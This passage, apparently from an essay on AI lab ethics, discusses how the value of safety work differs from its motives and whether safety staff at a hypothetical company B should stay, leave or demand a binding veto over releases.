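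The value of safety work often differs from the merit of the motives behind it. An engineer who builds a safety filter for a bonus does valuable work, but we have no reason to expect her to object if a bonus ever depends on removing it. A colleague might spend years on a method that he hopes will make AI safe, while managers use it mainly to speed up the next model. He may deserve admiration, but once he finds out what the managers are doing, his good intentions are no longer a reason to carry on as before. Leike continued his safety work at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and Mowshowitz lists him among Anthropic's best-known signatories of the 2026 letter.

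The members of B's team also did nothing wrong by approving a release that the evidence supported. If they knew the executives would have overruled them, though, they should not have let B tell the public that its safety team had the final say. They might still have done more good by staying, especially if the executives accepted improvements such as the filter.

They could decide in advance what would make them leave. Carlsmith, for example, has said he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if Anthropic keeps him from writing publicly as much as he wants to. A safety team could also agree to resign if the executives overruled a refusal. But at B the evidence was favourable, so the team never refused and the executives never had to overrule it. To find out whether their approval mattered, the team's members would have had to ask for a binding veto before they saw the results.
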